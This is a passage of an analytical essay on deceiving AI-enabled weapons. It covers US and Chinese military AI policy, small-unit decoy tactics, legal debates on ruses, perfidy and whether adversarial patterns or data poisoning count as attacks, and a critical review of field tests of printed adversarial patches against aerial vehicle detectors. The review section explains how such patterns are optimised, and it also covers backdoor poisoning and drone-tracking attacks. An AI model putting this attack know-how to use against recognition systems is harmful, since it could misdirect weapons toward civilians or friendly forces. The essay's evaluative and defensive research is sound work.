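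The argument that armed forces can manage the problem is therefore good when the first failure does little harm and is easy to notice. If that failure could be a strike on civilians or friendly troops, the force needs protection that works before the repair cycle begins, such as a limit on where the weapon operates.

### Supporters and critics in 2025 and 2026

*From Reliability to Fit*, a recent paper from the US Army War College, argues that armed forces can correct a model after it makes mistakes. It accepts that operators may not know at the time whether a model has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, but says they can in principle check afterwards and retrain the model if it was wrong. It considers trust harder to establish for generative AI used in intelligence analysis and planning.

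The Pentagon's leaders have adopted the emphasis on speed, but as a general AI policy rather than an answer to deception. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that "speed wins" in a memo quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. He told commanders to treat the speed of learning as a weapon and to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". The strategy memo from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, tells officials to rank AI projects by speed and impact. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes faster learning and "faster replacement of what does not work" as a plausible way to overtake China.

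That plan depends on someone finding out what doesn't work. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but argue that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate AI has not kept pace. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 made assurance (work to keep AI reliable and controllable) one of its four pillars. Kane and Chaudhry say it assigned no office or money to that work, while requiring the Pentagon to deploy new models within a month. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by how fast it adopts technology rather than how reliable that technology is. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not make up for weak testing.

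Chinese officers are also preparing to exploit flaws that the tests miss. Defense One reports that the People's Liberation Army has separate methods for attacking an enemy AI's data, algorithms and computing power. It also trains its own commanders to notice when their software is wrong and overrule it. Both sides can therefore practise adapting, so a fast American repair cycle helps only if it is faster than the Chinese one.

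DARPA's current position is more cautious than RAND's or Hegseth's. According to its *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), researchers have demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model. Zhang and colleagues found similar facts reassuring, but DARPA's *SABER*, which describes a two-year programme to attack military AI under realistic conditions, concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown". The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the model, when an opponent can also attack sensors, data and communications links. Retraining the model would not fix weaknesses in those other parts of the system.

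The programme will also examine how much secrecy helps. Its red team, the testers who play the opponent, will receive different amounts of information about the systems they attack, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). If they do nearly as well with little information as with a lot, RAND's advice to guard parameters and training data will still be prudent, but armed forces will have to rely much more on noticing attacks quickly.

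## The view that deceiving automated weapons is a legitimate defence

Some officers and analysts argue that soldiers who expect to be targeted by autonomous weapons should deceive the enemy's sensors, because drones, satellites and radio receivers watch the front almost constantly and troops often cannot hide. Critics and supporters of autonomous weapons, by contrast, both treat deception mainly as a problem for the weapon's owner. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) defines deception as deliberately misleading a foe into actions that serve the deceiver's goals.

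### A false radio call at Pokrovsk

Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post during the fighting at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he stands to gain if armies take his advice. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026), he recounts that on the night of 5 January 2025 his command post did not know who held a trench that its men were due to occupy the next day. He knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to check the trench, with an unarmed third person who was apparently a prisoner. The Russians had taken the trench. In later fighting, his side pretended to hold some positions while it evacuated survivors from others.

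Maurin concludes that deception can protect people and gather information, and that small units can do it cheaply with equipment they already have. He also argues that armies should now aim to deceive the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, as well as the enemy commander.

He proposes two measures of success. The first is whether the enemy spends more on engaging a decoy than the deceiver spent on making it, as can happen when defenders fire expensive interceptors at Russia's cheap decoy drones. If a decoy costs $2,000 and the round that destroys it costs $10,000, ten decoys must draw more than two rounds to pay for themselves. The second is whether the deception gives the deceiver freedom of action. Ten decoys that draw only one round but keep the enemy's drones busy while a unit crosses a road succeed by this measure, even though they cost more than the round.

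Maurin deceived people at Pokrovsk, and he describes the effect on automated classifiers as "my proposal, not an observed result". He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. He expects that a new false signature might work the first time a system meets it, and that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake. Even a decoy that the system rejects may use up computing capacity or an analyst's attention. If he is right, the deceiver has to keep changing decoys and the weapon's owner has to keep retraining the model, because each side adapts to the other.

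### Deception by small units and by drones

Maurin agrees with much of *Train to Lie* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) by Turner Shaw, who commands a US Army cavalry troop. Shaw points out that Army doctrine covers deception only by brigades and larger formations. A squad's position once mattered little to an enemy brigade commander, but a drone can now show a single foxhole to someone who controls artillery. Shaw therefore wants squads, platoons and companies to learn deception as a routine skill.

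His evidence comes from exercises. In Finland, the opposing force fired a lot of artillery at his troop's fake observation posts and did not find the real ones. Dummy mines then halted its leading tanks where anti-tank teams could hit them. After clearing the dummies, the force advanced less cautiously and drove into the real minefield. In Alaska, false radio signals drew a reconnaissance drone to an empty, heated tent, and the other side occasionally launched attack drones at the tent.

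The Alaskan exercise comes closest to what Maurin proposes, because one false reading determined where the drone looked and a second appeared to confirm the first. But a human operator still judged what the drone's sensors picked up. Shaw describes only successes, most of them his own unit's, and says the Army has no formal process for measuring how well such tricks work.

He also warns that a small deception can disrupt a larger one. A company commander who gives a wireless device a name suggesting brigade headquarters might draw the enemy towards the headquarters that the brigade is trying to hide. Shaw would let squad and platoon leaders use decoys with purely local effects, and company commanders use somewhat larger ones, as long as they notify a superior. Maurin prefers a single plan that combines deceptions from the smallest units up to a corps.

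U.S. Army leaders share the worry about constant observation. *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from the Army's vice chief of staff, warns that concealment and surprise are becoming "increasingly difficult" and calls for large numbers of robots and autonomous systems. Trevithick reports in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* (2026) that deception is emerging as a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

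American Patriot air-defence units are poorly equipped for this kind of deception. According to the Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, they have no decoys of their own and need permission from higher headquarters to use any, while Ukrainian brigades and even single batteries often use them. The article argues that weapons with automatic threat recognition create a need for "good enough" decoys.

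Analysts disagree about who should carry out this deception. CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* recommends specialist formations, each led by a colonel, that would train other units and keep libraries of signatures to imitate. The Modern War Institute's *Deceive or Die* calls for ordinary brigade, battalion and company commanders to use deception routinely. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame*, which draws on the unit that plays the enemy at the National Training Center, gives similar advice to battalions.

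Neither of Maurin's measures accounts for the people who live near a decoy, so a decoy that draws an expensive missile into a village could succeed by both. Shaw's approval levels also leave out nearby residents, since the levels depend on which part of the enemy force a deception is meant to affect.

### Ruses, perfidy and people nearby

The law of armed conflict allows armies to trick each other. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples of permitted ruses. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules. Maurin's radio call was a ruse of this kind because he posed as a soldier in a trench, whom the Russians were free to attack.

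Perfidy, by contrast, means leading enemies to believe that the law requires them to spare someone, or entitles them to protection, while intending to betray that trust. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way. A soldier who feigns surrender and then opens fire commits perfidy. A separate rule forbids misusing the red cross emblem even if nobody is hurt, so an army may not paint a red cross on a real rocket launcher, though it may build a dummy one.

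A lawful ruse can still endanger bystanders, and the deceiver's duties to them depend on whether the ruse counts as an attack. Attackers must check that their target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and hold fire if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality). If the ruse is not an attack, the proportionality rule does not apply, but the force must still take constant care to spare civilians and, as far as feasible, protect those under its control from the dangers of the fighting.

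### When a deception counts as an attack

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so a force defending itself can be an attacker in law. A sticker or a tampered data set is not violent in itself, so using one may not count as an attack. Lawyers faced the same difficulty with cyberattacks, and many now ask whether an operation has violent effects.

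In the International Review of the Red Cross article *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) applies that approach to adversarial patterns and data poisoning. The title refers to an imagined case in which an opponent poisons a weapon so that it classifies anyone in sunglasses as a civilian, then gives sunglasses to its soldiers.

Kwik first has to settle who controls a misdirected weapon. If a hacker takes it over completely, the hacker is the attacker. If a tank crew obeys a fake radio order to shoot at its own side, most people would blame the crew for believing it. It is harder to judge a case where an opponent misdirects a weapon with a pattern that no person would notice, because the weapon's owner launched it and the opponent influenced what it hit.

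The Oslo Manual, a non-binding text published by international experts in 2020, ties responsibility to the degree and duration of control. Its commentary treats someone who interferes with a weapon as the attacker if they choose its target or type of target, or if they intend it to hit civilians or strike indiscriminately. If they merely foresee indiscriminate strikes, the owner remains the attacker and the person interfering may have breached only the lighter duties. The lawyer William Boothby similarly distinguishes taking over a weapon from a "parry", which redirects violence away from its intended target without using the weapon as one's own.

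Kwik thinks foresight should be enough to give the deceiver an attacker's duties. Even a careful owner may be unable to detect an adversarial pattern before the weapon fires. If the deceiver doesn't have those duties, nobody who knows about the trick has to weigh the danger to civilians.

| What the deceiver is trying to cause | Is the deception an attack, according to Kwik? |
|---|---|
| A strike on the weapon owner's forces | Yes |
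| A strike on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Wasted fire, wherever it lands | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| Errors of any kind | Yes, if the harm was reasonably foreseeable |
| A failure to recognise the deceiver's forces | Normally no |

The sunglasses belong in the last row, because they make the weapon less violent. Kwik acknowledges a broader reading under which seriously impairing the enemy's operations is also an attack. Even under that reading, the wearers would have little trouble meeting an attacker's duties, since the sunglasses add little risk for civilians.

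How much a deceiver can foresee depends on the method and the place. Someone who poisons training data may not know when or where the enemy will use the weapon, so Kwik considers poisoning less likely to count as an attack. Poisoning is more likely to count if it creates a backdoor, an error that the deceiver can choose when to trigger. Making a weapon detect tanks that aren't there is much more dangerous in a city than in an open field.

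### Posing as a civilian to a machine

Kwik leans towards the view that soldiers do not commit perfidy by wearing a pattern that makes a weapon label them as civilians or Red Cross staff. He reads the rule against perfidy as protecting human trust, which a machine following its programming does not have. He thinks the case for calling it perfidy is stronger if a human operator cancels a strike because of the false label. Intent also matters, because soldiers who only want to hide from the weapon may not know which label it gives them.

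He admits that one could instead treat the weapon as an extension of its owner's will, so that deceiving it deceives the owner. A practical reason to prefer that reading is that an enemy that learns to ignore faked "medic" labels will also hit real medics, whether or not the fakes ever deceived a human. But the protocol's ban on perfidy covers only killing, injuring and capturing, so soldiers who use a false label only to retreat might not violate the ban on either reading.

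Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on a military roof and call off the strike. His first instinct is that this is not human shielding, because it endangers no real civilians, though he thinks the opposite view is arguable.

### An invented case: a dummy launcher beside homes

Suppose an army defending a town puts a dummy rocket launcher in a field next to occupied houses, although an empty quarry would have worked just as well. The enemy sends a loitering munition to search the district for launchers and attack without further approval. It dives on the dummy, and the blast kills two people in the nearest house.

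The deceiver's dummy is lawful because it imitates a military object. Its position is much harder to defend, because the deceiver wanted the enemy to fire at that field, knew that people lived beside it and had a safer site. Placing the dummy there probably breaches the duty of constant care, even if it does not count as an attack.

If Kwik's test applied to ordinary dummies, the deceiver would also have had to weigh proportionality. The difference would matter most if there were no quarry and every possible site lay near homes. The duty of care might then allow the decoy if the deceiver first did what it could to move the residents away, but Kwik's test would still forbid it if the remaining danger to them was excessive compared with the benefit of saving a real launcher. If the deceiver had chosen the field because dead civilians would embarrass the enemy, the Oslo Manual and Kwik would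 both treat the deception as an unlawful attack by the deceiver.

The deceiver's breach does not release the commander who launched the munition from an attacker's duties. Firing at a dummy by mistake is not unlawful in itself, because commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them. But this commander knew that armies use dummies and could have found out that the district contained homes. The ICRC holds that a user must be satisfied, when activating the weapon, that every possible strike would be lawful, which would give the commander a strong reason to narrow the search area. Anyone who could still have stopped the munition after the danger became clear had a duty to do so.

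The commander may also have acted lawfully, even though the strike killed two people. Perhaps there was good evidence of real launchers in the district, and the expected harm from hitting one in that field would not have been excessive. Even if the commander was careless, a war crime generally requires intent or knowledge, so the more likely consequence is that the commander's state owes compensation.

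The munition's maker bears the least responsibility under the law of armed conflict, which requires states to review new weapons. Kwik says commanders may generally rely on that review but must watch for signs that an opponent has compromised a weapon. He thinks a state is easier to fault if it recklessly approved a model trained on unsafe data than if a skilled opponent got past reasonable security.

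The maker might still face a claim in a national court. In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Boyle* decision of 1988 protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A maker that concealed tests showing that its munition attacked dummies would have a weaker defence, though the bereaved family might struggle to bring a case at all.

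### Objections to Kwik's test

One objection is that too many defensive measures would count as attacks if foreseeing harm were enough. People who jam a missile aimed at their city can foresee that it may come down among houses. If that made them attackers, they would have to weigh proportionality within seconds for a missile that somebody else fired. Boothby's idea of a parry fits this case better.

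Kwik can reply that his test is meant for methods specific to AI, which a weapon's owner often can't detect, whereas every owner knows about jamming. That reply is reasonable, but it also excludes the dummy launcher, because decoys are at least as familiar as jamming. The commander in the invented case would then be the only attacker, and the deceiver would be responsible only for its lack of care.

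The protocol's definition of an attack raises another difficulty, because the violence must be "against the adversary". During the Second World War the British sent Germany false intelligence reports that caused it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods in Britain. Kwik presumes that the British wanted to draw the bombs away from military targets. The harm was foreseeable, but it seems odd to say that Britain attacked its own citizens. If Britain did wrong, it is more natural to say that it breached its duty to protect civilians under its own control. That duty would apply to the dummy launcher too.

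Kwik's test might also excuse armies that hardly test their weapons. He limits their responsibility to deceptions that they could foresee and identify, so they might claim that they could not have foreseen any. Courts could prevent this by asking what a reasonable army would have discovered, which would make the quality of testing part of the legal case.

The test depends on what the deceiver knew, which Kwik concedes will often be hard to prove, especially if the deceiver removes the pattern after the strike. He suggests inferring this knowledge from the technique, since someone who triggers a backdoor at a chosen moment almost certainly wanted the result. He expects the test mainly to help armies that are trying to obey the law. He also wants weapon owners to keep good records, because they may be the only ones able to work out what went wrong. But an owner whose weapon has killed civilians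 has an interest in concluding that an opponent tricked it.

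## Do attacks on image recognition work outside the laboratory?

The legal arguments about stickers and sunglasses assume that a pattern can fool a real weapon. Most of the evidence comes from tests on image files, where the attacker can set every pixel and knows exactly how the object will appear. Researchers have also printed adversarial patterns and photographed them on cars and model cars. Some of these patterns sharply lowered a recogniser's scores, and others had no measurable effect. None of these tests used a military recogniser or a weapon in flight.

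### How the search for a pattern works

To hide a car, an attacker with a copy of the model adds an arbitrary pattern to pictures of the car. The attacker then makes many small changes to the pattern, each of which lowers the model's score for the car, without changing the model itself.

A pattern computed for one photograph may fail in the next, where the car is smaller, turned or in shadow. Researchers therefore look for a pattern that lowers the average score over many views. In general terms, they choose the pattern *p* that minimises

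E[*S*(*p*, *c*)]

where *c* stands for viewing conditions such as distance, angle and light, *S* is the score that the recogniser gives the object under those conditions, and E is the average over all the conditions the attacker expects.

A low average score does not guarantee that a car is hidden. Suppose a car scores 0.9 from each of four directions, and the recogniser reports anything above 0.5. One pattern cuts the score to 0.1 from one direction and leaves the other three unchanged, so the average is 0.7. Another cuts the score to 0.6 from all four directions. The second pattern has the lower average, yet the recogniser still reports the car from every direction.

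Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much an attack weakens when one pattern has to work for many vehicles, heights and angles. They used simulated aerial images and a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. On a sample of 24 images, printable patterns made separately for each image defeated the model every time, while a single shared printable pattern defeated it on 42% of them. With the shared pattern, most of the vehicle pixels that the model missed were underneath the pattern, as one would expect if it were simply covering part of the vehicle.

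### From image files to printed patterns

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) trace how these attacks moved from digital files to the physical world in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to see could make a network mislabel a photograph with high confidence, but the attacker had to alter the image file itself. Kurakin and colleagues later printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, which weakened the attack. Another group found that changes in the camera's distance and angle also weakened it.

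Researchers responded to this problem by averaging over many views, which produced the turtle that a classifier identified as a rifle. Others confined the changes to a patch that an attacker could print. In 2019 Thys and colleagues used printed patches to hide people from a recogniser, but the patches worked poorly against the next version of that recogniser, which was better at finding small objects. Two early studies of overhead images tested patterns only in image files.

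### RAND's two experiments

Zhang and colleagues at RAND first tested attacks on a small image classifier. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it, and to 18% when the attacker knew nothing. The photographs were only 32 pixels square, and the attacker could change every pixel. Shuffling the pixels before analysis made the attacks much less effective but cut the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images by 20%.

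Their second experiment was closer to a real operation. They drove a Jeep around a remote property with thick vegetation and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. Three recognisers, each trained on a different collection of overhead images, searched the video for the vehicle. The attackers designed their patterns with full knowledge of all three. When added digitally to images, the patterns reduced detection almost to zero. When printed and placed on the real Jeep, they sometimes made a recogniser outline it wrongly, for example as two objects. The effect disappeared above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

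The digital and printed tests are hard to compare because the scenery changed along with the medium. For the digital test, the experimenters added patterns to the image collections on which they had trained the models. The setting was also hard for the models. Two of the three had been trained on pictures of towns, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even when it carried no pattern. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the printed patterns' effect with sample frames but give no detection rates, so it is hard to tell how much the patterns added to errors the models were already making.

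The altitude limit exists because the camera must resolve the details of a pattern for them to affect the recogniser, and from high up they blur together. The limit depends on the lens and the pattern, so it will not always be 100 feet.

This limit most helps aircraft that stay far away. As a munition dives on its target, its camera captures the pattern in increasing detail, although the munition may already have locked on by then.

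### One sighting every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argue that even an excellent pattern could not keep a moving vehicle hidden. They calculate that if the pattern worked in 99% of frames, the recogniser would still identify the vehicle on average once every 3.3 seconds (100 frames at 30 frames a second), often enough for good software to build an accurate track.

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are unrelated, an assumption acknowledged in a note. But successive frames show almost the same scene, so a pattern that works from one direction in a certain light will probably still work a thirtieth of a second later.

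Suppose instead that conditions stay the same for five seconds at a time, so the pattern either works or fails for the whole five seconds. The recogniser still detects the vehicle in 1% of frames overall, but its chance of detecting it at least once in ten seconds is only 2%, compared with 95% if the errors are independent. The average time between the pattern's failures rises from 3.3 seconds to more than eight minutes.

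Some test results show errors clustering in this way. When Shrestha and colleagues photographed model cars from seven camera positions, a printed pattern lowered the recogniser's confidence by 0.15 at one position and by about 0.01 or less at the other six.

The claim also depends on how the tracking software handles a single detection. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in 3.3 seconds. If the software needs three consecutive detections to start a track, it would wait about nine hours on average, even with independent errors. If it needs only two detections within ten seconds, it would have an 80% chance of starting a track in that time, but this looser rule would also let through more false positives.

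The argument is therefore fairly persuasive for an aircraft that can watch a vehicle for several minutes from changing angles, but much weaker for a munition that approaches from one direction and has a few seconds to find its target.

### Later tests on cars and models

Du and colleagues tested printed patterns at about the same time as RAND and concluded that the patterns pose a realistic threat. They fitted three cars with patterns and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony and from a drone, at heights of 40 and 60 metres, both above RAND's 100-foot cut-off. They used YOLOv3, a widely used recognition model from 2018, and trained it further on overhead pictures of cars. The patterns cut the cars' scores to between 20% and 75% of normal.

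Four papers from 2026 address this question. Woo and Lee compared patterns in image files with printed ones (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*). Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology in China tested computer-generated camouflage on a scale-model car (*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*). Shrestha and colleagues photographed printed decals on die-cast models. Wang, Lau and colleagues tested a way of training recognisers to resist such patterns (*ARMOR*).

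| Study | Model attacked | What the attacker knew | Physical test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Three vehicle recognisers | Everything about the models | A Jeep filmed from a drone | Some effect at low altitude, none above about 100 feet |
| Du and colleagues | YOLOv3 | Everything about the model, plus footage of the sites | Three cars filmed from 40 and 60 metres | Scores fell to 20–75% of normal |
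| Woo and Lee | YOLOv3 | Everything about the model | Figures identical to those of Du and colleagues | As above |
| Liu and colleagues | Recognisers of several designs | Everything about four, nothing about the others | A 1:18 scale model car | Success in 66% of cases with access and 71–73% without |
| Shrestha and colleagues | RetinaNet, a recogniser from 2017 | Everything about the model | Two die-cast models, 21 usable pairs of photographs | No successes |
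| Wang and colleagues | YOLOv3, with and without the defence | The original model and the training images, but not the defence | Printed patterns on car roofs | Average score of 0.01 without the defence and 0.75 with it |

Three of these papers depend largely on one street and a few cars, so they provide less independent evidence than three separate studies would. Woo and Lee cite Du and colleagues in the heading of their table of physical results. The values and total numbers of video frames match exactly, so the table cannot count as a second field test. Wang and colleagues train and test their defence mainly on pictures of the street that Du and colleagues filmed.

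Shrestha and colleagues say two independent studies point to a gap between digital and physical results. One is by Woo and Lee, and the other is by Hartnett, a co-author of the RAND report. To show such a gap, Woo and Lee use physical results first published by Du and colleagues, who presented them as evidence that the attack works.

The same attack can hide one car and fail to hide another, even in the same car park. A car that normally scores 0.9 and keeps 20% of its score ends up at 0.18, below the usual reporting threshold of 0.5. A car that keeps 75% ends up at about 0.68, and the recogniser still reports it. Du and colleagues also found that the design that worked best in image files of the street did not work best once printed. Woo and Lee suggest that small positioning errors and changes of viewpoint weaken a printed pattern, whereas in an image file the attacker controls both position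 and viewpoint.

### How much the attacker had to know

In Du and colleagues' tests, the attacker had a complete copy of the recogniser and computed each pattern from pictures of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. An opponent who expects a drone from an unknown direction would not have such pictures, and usually would not have a copy of the recogniser either.

The Harbin results suggest that an attacker may need much less access to the target recogniser. Liu and colleagues computed their camouflage in a simulator using four recognisers they had full access to, then tested it on those four and on others. In the simulator, the camouflage pushed the score below 0.5 in 77% of cases for the original four and in 80–82% for the others. On the model car, success rates were about ten percentage points lower. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to differences between the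 simulated scenes and the places where they took their photographs.

The attack worked slightly better on the models the attackers had no access to, though this may be because the four known models were harder to fool. The result is still evidence against relying on secrecy, and the attack clearly improves on the 2019 patterns that failed against the next version of the same recogniser. All the simulated views came from within 40 metres, so the result provides little evidence about an aircraft farther away.

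### What the scale-model tests can show

Tests on scale models are cheap and repeatable. With the same camera, a 1:18 model car photographed from two metres fills as much of the picture as a full-size car photographed from 36 metres. But haze, vibration and the way a large painted surface reflects sunlight do not scale down with the model, so Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

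Their test gave the opposite result from the one in Harbin. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs taken within the planned range of distances. It succeeded only in a closer view outside that range, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. Several differences could explain the contrast. The Chinese camouflage covered much more of the car, and many of the simulated views used to design it were closer. Shrestha and colleagues also used only colours that their printer could reproduce and details that a camera could resolve from the intended height.

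In simulation, those limits greatly reduced the success rate. In one matched comparison, it fell from 4.2% for an unrestricted pattern to 0.1% for one that met all of the physical and design limits. Success also depended on distance and angle. When the camera looked almost straight down, a larger pattern succeeded against the model that marks vehicle pixels 69% of the time from below 30 metres and 4% of the time from above 50 metres. The pattern never succeeded when the camera looked from far off to the side.

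The decal failed in all 21 physical trials, but that does not prove it is harmless. In simulation, it succeeded 12.1% of the time from nearly overhead. If the true physical rate were the same, 21 independent trials would all fail about 7% of the time. Shrestha and colleagues therefore conclude only that the true rate is probably no higher than 13.3%, the usual 95% upper limit for 21 trials without a success.

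Even that limit may be too low, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If pictures from the same position tend to succeed or fail together, there are only about seven independent trials, and the limit rises to roughly 35%.

### What an ordinary sticker does

Any object on a car hides part of it, so a test needs to compare computed patterns with ordinary ones. In digital tests by Du and colleagues, random patterns cut the average score by 22–51% and computed ones by 60–88%. They did not report a similar comparison for their printed patterns, so it is unclear how much of the outdoor effect came from the computation.

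In another example from image files, Woo and Lee measured average precision, which reflects how well a recogniser finds and outlines objects without false alarms. It was 56% for unaltered images, 20% with a random pattern added and 6% with a computed pattern of the same size. Most of the drop therefore came from adding any pattern at all.

In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, computing the decal's pattern mattered even less against recognisers that draw a box around each vehicle. These recognisers missed a vehicle in 3–7% of cases with a computed decal and in 1–5% with an ordinary design of the same size. The computed decal's advantage was never more than 2.6 percentage points. It was far larger against some models that mark individual pixels, up to 60 points against one, but less than 2 points against another.

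A computed pattern may hide a tank because of its design or simply because it covers part of the vehicle. The opponent has no reason to care which, but the weapon's owner does, because the two call for different defences. Keeping the model secret makes a computed pattern harder to produce, but does not stop an opponent from covering part of the tank with something ordinary. Training the recogniser on partly covered vehicles may help against both.

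### A defence that uses random patterns

Wang and colleagues built their defence on this idea. They put random patterns on the cars in the training pictures and blacked out everything around the cars, so that the recogniser would rely on features of the car that survive such interference. They then trained it on a mixture of blacked-out and complete pictures. The method needs no extra labelled data because it uses the boxes that people have already drawn around each car, which helps when a site provides only a few hundred pictures. Their main test used 780 images for training and 63 for evaluation.

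The table shows the average scores for cars. A score above 0.5 normally counts as a detection.

| Test | Original model | Retrained on local pictures | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital pattern, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Digital pattern, attacker aware of the defence | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed pattern, attacker unaware of the defence | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
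| Motion blur, no pattern | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Motion blur, printed pattern | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The score of 0.01 is the strongest evidence in these studies that a printed pattern can work. An average that low means the original model detected the car in at most about 3% of frames. The attack therefore came close to the 99% success rate that RAND assumed in order to favour the attacker. But the original model had not been trained on pictures of this street, and ordinary retraining on local pictures raised the score to 0.38 without any special defence.

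ARMOR brought the average well above 0.5, and the gain held up when the researchers printed the pattern. But they did not print a pattern designed by an attacker who knew about the defence. In digital tests of such patterns, the average score ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48 across several variants of the attack. The lowest score is just below the threshold, and a determined opponent would look for the variant that works best.

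The defence also did worse on blurred images without any pattern, where ARMOR scored 0.65 and the ordinary retrained model scored 0.95. Blur is common when a drone moves quickly, so if an opponent rarely uses patterns, the defence might make a force miss more targets than the patterns would. The defence's value also depends on the score a weapon requires before it fires. If that score were 0.8, the weapon would not fire at the average car with a printed pattern, even with ARMOR.

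One stage of the training, which used only images with blacked-out backgrounds, also made the recogniser detect cars that were not there. Its average precision on ordinary images fell from 100% to 64%. Adding complete pictures to the training corrected this. The researchers did not test whether the finished model is easier to fool with decoys, a weakness that would matter in a weapon as much as missing vehicles does.

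### Tracking errors and poisoned data

Some attacks disrupt the tracking of an object without hiding it. Woo and Lee cite work from 2024 in which printed patterns made software that follows several objects at once confuse one with another. FlyTrap, an attack developed by researchers at the University of California, Irvine, targets drones that use a camera to follow a person. In the researchers' tests, it drew drones close enough that they could be captured or crash. The researchers showed the effect on commercial drones as well as on systems whose workings they knew.

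A similar error in a weapon could make it fire too early or miss. Woo and Lee suggest checking whether a recogniser's output is consistent between frames. That could expose a car that keeps vanishing and reappearing, but a gradual error in distance may look consistent. The FlyTrap researchers designed their attack with this in mind. A separate distance sensor would be a better check. A fixed minimum distance would also limit the harm to a drone that only needs to follow someone, but a munition that must hit its target cannot use one.

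*AutoDetect* (2025) studied data poisoning in military object recognition, using a small collection of pictures of military and civilian vehicles. The researchers made a model err when a chosen pattern appeared, but only after tampering with a substantial share of the training pictures. They doubt that an opponent could easily do this in practice. An army that relies on public image collections or ready-made models may be an easier target because it has less control over what goes into them.

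The defence uses a small network that learns to reproduce pieces of normal pictures. When it reproduces a piece badly, that piece may contain a planted pattern. The method separated clean pictures from poisoned ones better than existing tools, and used less time and memory. It checks for odd patches in the picture, so it may miss attacks that change only the labels.

If such a tool wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 clean pictures, people would have 1,000 false alarms to inspect. The researchers say that testing the danger and the defence properly will require much larger military data sets.

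### What a convincing field test would need

A convincing test would use the recogniser from a particular weapon, full-size vehicles outdoors, and a camera that approaches at the speed and angles the weapon would use. It should include vehicle types and surroundings that the attackers did not see when they computed their patterns. Separate teams should attack with full, partial and no knowledge of the model, since the Harbin results and the RAND report differ on how much this knowledge matters in practice. At least one team should know about any defence and have time to work around it.

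Testers need to compare each pattern with the bare vehicle, a plain covering of the same size, a random pattern and ordinary camouflage, all under the same conditions. Without the bare vehicle, they might credit the pattern with misses caused by fog or a poor recogniser. They need the other three to tell whether an opponent gains anything by computing the pattern.

Testers should count separate approaches, not video frames. A ten-second approach contains 300 frames, but they may amount to little more than one trial. If a pattern fails in all 59 of 59 independent approaches, testers can say with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%. To show that the rate is below 1%, they need 299 failures and no successes. Those figures apply to one pattern under one set of conditions, so a wider claim needs more approaches. Testers should publish the patterns' failures as well as their successes.

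Tests should measure what the weapon does. An attack can halve the average score without hiding a vehicle, and a short gap in detection may not matter if the tracker fills it. Tests should record whether the weapon found the vehicle, how long it kept the track, whether it would have released, and what it would have hit. They should also include runs with nothing to attack, because a defence that finds every hidden tank by reporting tanks everywhere would make the weapon more dangerous.

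## Can decoys make a weapon fire at the wrong thing or too soon?

Researchers mostly tested printed patterns as a way to hide vehicles. An opponent can also use decoys to draw fire, and most of the evidence about that comes from war. The weapons involved were mainly missiles and guns that used radar and fixed rules rather than a trained recogniser, and in some cases people decided when to fire. Nobody can repeat a battle without the decoy, so it is often hard to tell how much difference the decoy made.

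### The missiles that hit Atlantic Conveyor

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets fired Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers Hermes and Invincible. The missiles hit Atlantic Conveyor, a container ship carrying helicopters and stores, and twelve people aboard died.

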